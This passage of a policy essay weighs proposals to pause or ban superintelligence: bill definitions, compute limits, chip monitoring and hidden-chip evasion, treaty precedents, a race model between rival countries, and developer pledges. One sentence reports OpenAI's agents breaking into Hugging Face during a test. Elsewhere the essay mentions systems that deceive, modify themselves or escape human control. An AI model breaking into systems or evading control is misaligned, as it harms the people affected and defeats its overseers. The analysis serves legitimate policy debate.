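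The difference is large. Suppose that, on 100 intellectual tasks, an AI system matches the average adult in 85, beats the average adult in 70 and beats the best expert in 15. Under the earlier wording, it is probably superintelligence already. Under the later wording, it is superintelligence if "human" means an average person, but not if it means the best one. A different choice of tasks would also change the numbers. The best models of December 2026 could plausibly fall under the earlier wording, although few people would call them superintelligent.

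The bill's alternative definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This definition describes the danger better, but nobody can safely test for that ability, so a developer might not know that it had broken the law until the system acted.

Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying their own functions. Inspectors can look for these characteristics before a disaster, but read broadly, they cover many systems. A model that bluffs in a game deceives people, and an agent that rewrites its own notes arguably modifies its own functions.

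Another Senate bill, which Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, avoids some of this trouble. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would set up a programme to assess systems that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and perhaps modify themselves to get around human control. Its terms are no more exact than Sanders and Casar's, but the vagueness does less harm because Hawley's bill orders an evaluation, while theirs could send an engineer to prison.

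The usual way to define which systems a pause or ban covers is to set a limit on computing power. Like the blood alcohol limit for drivers, this is an imperfect measure of danger, but people can know beforehand whether they are breaking the law, and officials can measure whether they have. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites researchers who treat training compute only as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous.

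The limit on training computation is a poor boundary between controllable and uncontrollable systems. It doesn't measure what tools a system has or whether anyone can stop it. A specialised model that designs viruses could be far below the limit. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total. Aguirre's limit on operations per second partly addresses this. A fixed limit would also become less strict as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about two years.

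### Whether inspectors could find violations

Miotti compares the industry behind advanced AI with the nuclear weapons industry. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Large data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images.

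Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight treaty proposals and divided enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect that inspectors could do the first two with existing methods. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site, and governments could halt chip production because so few factories are involved.

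Finding hidden chips is harder, and it gets harder as the legal limit falls. Satellites can reliably detect a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. Assuming that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is typical of a well-run training job, a hidden group of chips would reach the proposed limits in these times:

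| Limit | 100 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI) | 9½ months | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ operations (Sanders–Casar pause) | 8 years | 1 month |
| 10²⁷ operations (Aguirre) | about 800 years | 8 years |

Breaking Aguirre's limit within a year would take about 80,000 chips, an operation large enough for satellites to spot easily. Given enough time, someone could break MIRI's limit with 100 chips, which use no more power than a large supermarket. A stricter limit gives a wider margin of safety in theory but is much harder to enforce with satellites, which is presumably why MIRI wants chips gathered into monitored sites with inspectors inside.

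Inspectors would start with incomplete records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could do better. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners it couldn't identify. If 1 percent of the 4.5 million were in hidden sites and somebody could connect them, those chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about a week.

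Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the start of an agreement, they would have to search for hidden chips only at the start. Any chips that stayed hidden would wear out and fall behind newer models. Aguirre would also build controls into the chips, so that each one works only in an approved place, connects only to approved chips, and stops when its licence to compute runs out. These controls can't help with chips already sold, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis.

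Algorithms are harder to police than chips. Responding to a different call for a moratorium, a reader of Persuasion objected that developing the right algorithm takes less computing power than running it at full scale, and that nobody outside the building can tell what the scientists inside are working on. MIRI proposes restricting the research itself and relying on interviews and whistleblowers. This might work, but governments would then decide which ideas in computer science people may pursue. Opponents are right to count that against the treaty, even if the treaty is worthwhile overall.

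Earlier bans have had mixed results. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as a precedent because that treaty has 191 parties and preserves access to peaceful nuclear technology. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and have nuclear weapons, as does North Korea, which announced that it was leaving. So the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. Slowing the spread might not be enough for a technology that could harm every country if one country lost control of it. Miotti adds that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the treaty only came into force in 1970, so it can't be the whole explanation.

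The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer was easier to check because anyone can measure the air. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities acted. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, so AI treaties have to rely on counting chips.

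### Whether rivals would continue

Many opponents reject a pause or ban mainly because they think a country that stopped would hand the lead to its rivals. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry had raised this objection to a pause in the United States alone. Trump said in a speech at the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability that countries compete over by building up computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. It also argues that China knows it is behind in the best models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. NIPP compares this with Germany's conduct under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control.

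Part of this objection doesn't apply to the treaty proposals, because they would cap computing power and chip production, which inspectors can count, unlike talent and ideas. The argument about China's incentives is more serious, but its strength depends on how likely people are to control a superintelligence once they have it.

Suppose two countries each have to choose whether to race or stop. For either of them, being the only one to control a superintelligence is worth 10 points, while seeing the rival control one costs 20. If nobody builds one, the score is 0, and if whoever builds one loses control of it, everyone loses 100. When both race, each is equally likely to win. These scores are invented, but they show how the choice works. If the builder has an 80 percent chance of keeping control, one country's average results are:

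| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 0 | −36 |
| **Race** | −12 | −24 |

Each country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival stops or races. Both would prefer that neither build anything, but each needs to know that the other has stopped. In this situation, reliable inspections could be enough to hold an agreement together.

If the chance of keeping control is 95 percent instead, racing against a rival that has stopped is worth 4.5 points on average. Each country would then race whatever the other did, and an agreement would need heavy penalties as well as inspections. With these scores, this becomes true at about 91 percent. Much of the disagreement about rivals is therefore about controllability. Miotti thinks no country has an interest in anyone building a superintelligence, including itself, because he thinks nobody could control it. Trump's remark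 makes sense only if the winner stays in control.

A pause by one country is still unattractive, because stopping alone has the worst result in the table. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports the view that the United States needs either an enforceable and verifiable treaty with China or some way to hold back Chinese AI if it is to be as cautious as the dangers warrant. The Sanders–Casar bill would start the American pause at once and direct the government to seek agreements abroad, so the United States might stop alone for a time. The American lead would make a short pause less risky than a long one. But the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement on AI, and a pause that lasted until there was one could be very long.

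### Lost benefits, and rules for uses

A ban would also have victims, though nobody could identify them. About 60 million people die each year. If a controllable superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million preventable deaths. Those deaths would also be irreversible, which weakens the claim that waiting keeps every option open.

The same arithmetic can support waiting. A one-percentage-point reduction in the chance that all 8 billion people die saves 80 million lives on average, as many as would be lost in about 13 years of that delay. Someone who thinks waiting would reduce the risk by a tenth of a point should accept only 16 months of delay. The calculation leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent, and counting them would favour a longer wait.

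How much people would lose also depends on which systems are covered. Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A protein-structure predictor would be legal under any of the proposals if its training stayed below the limit on computing power. But a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations would also stop companies from training new general models that help scientists, write software and find security flaws, even if those models weren't superintelligent. Aguirre's much higher limit would stop fewer of them.

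Many opponents of pauses or bans would rather regulate AI by its uses. The law already treats a medical device differently from a toy, even when both contain the same chip. A regulator who checks an AI system for one use doesn't have to define intelligence or guess what the system might become. This approach is sensible for narrow systems, and it also works for general models as long as harm comes from a use that somebody has chosen.

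A list of permitted uses fails when a system does something that nobody chose. Such a list wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face during a test. A rule about how developers contain systems in training might have, and it wouldn't require a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI took a similar position on the Sanders–Casar bill. He praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

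### What developers have promised

AI companies have said they would pause or stop development under some conditions. Sanders's office collected several of these pledges in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In 2023, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its AI advanced faster than its safeguards. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. OpenAI also wrote in November 2025 that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to robustly align and control it.

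These statements share much of the argument for prohibition. The main difference from the proposed bans is that the company judges whether it has met the condition. The statements also allow a company to develop a superintelligence before deciding whether to deploy it, which offers little protection if the system can escape during training.

Sanders's office wrote that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their words. This was too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August. But OpenAI decided when to stop and restart, and its rivals were free to continue in the meantime.

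Some executives say they would stop for longer if others did too. According to Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that on the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, technology executives were urging the UN to act.

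A conditional promise like this commits a company to little while nobody can check whether the others have stopped. Executives who mean it could make the condition easier to meet by letting inspectors into their data centres before any treaty requires it. Some of their employees want to go further. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the Sanders–Casar bill by name. He said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."
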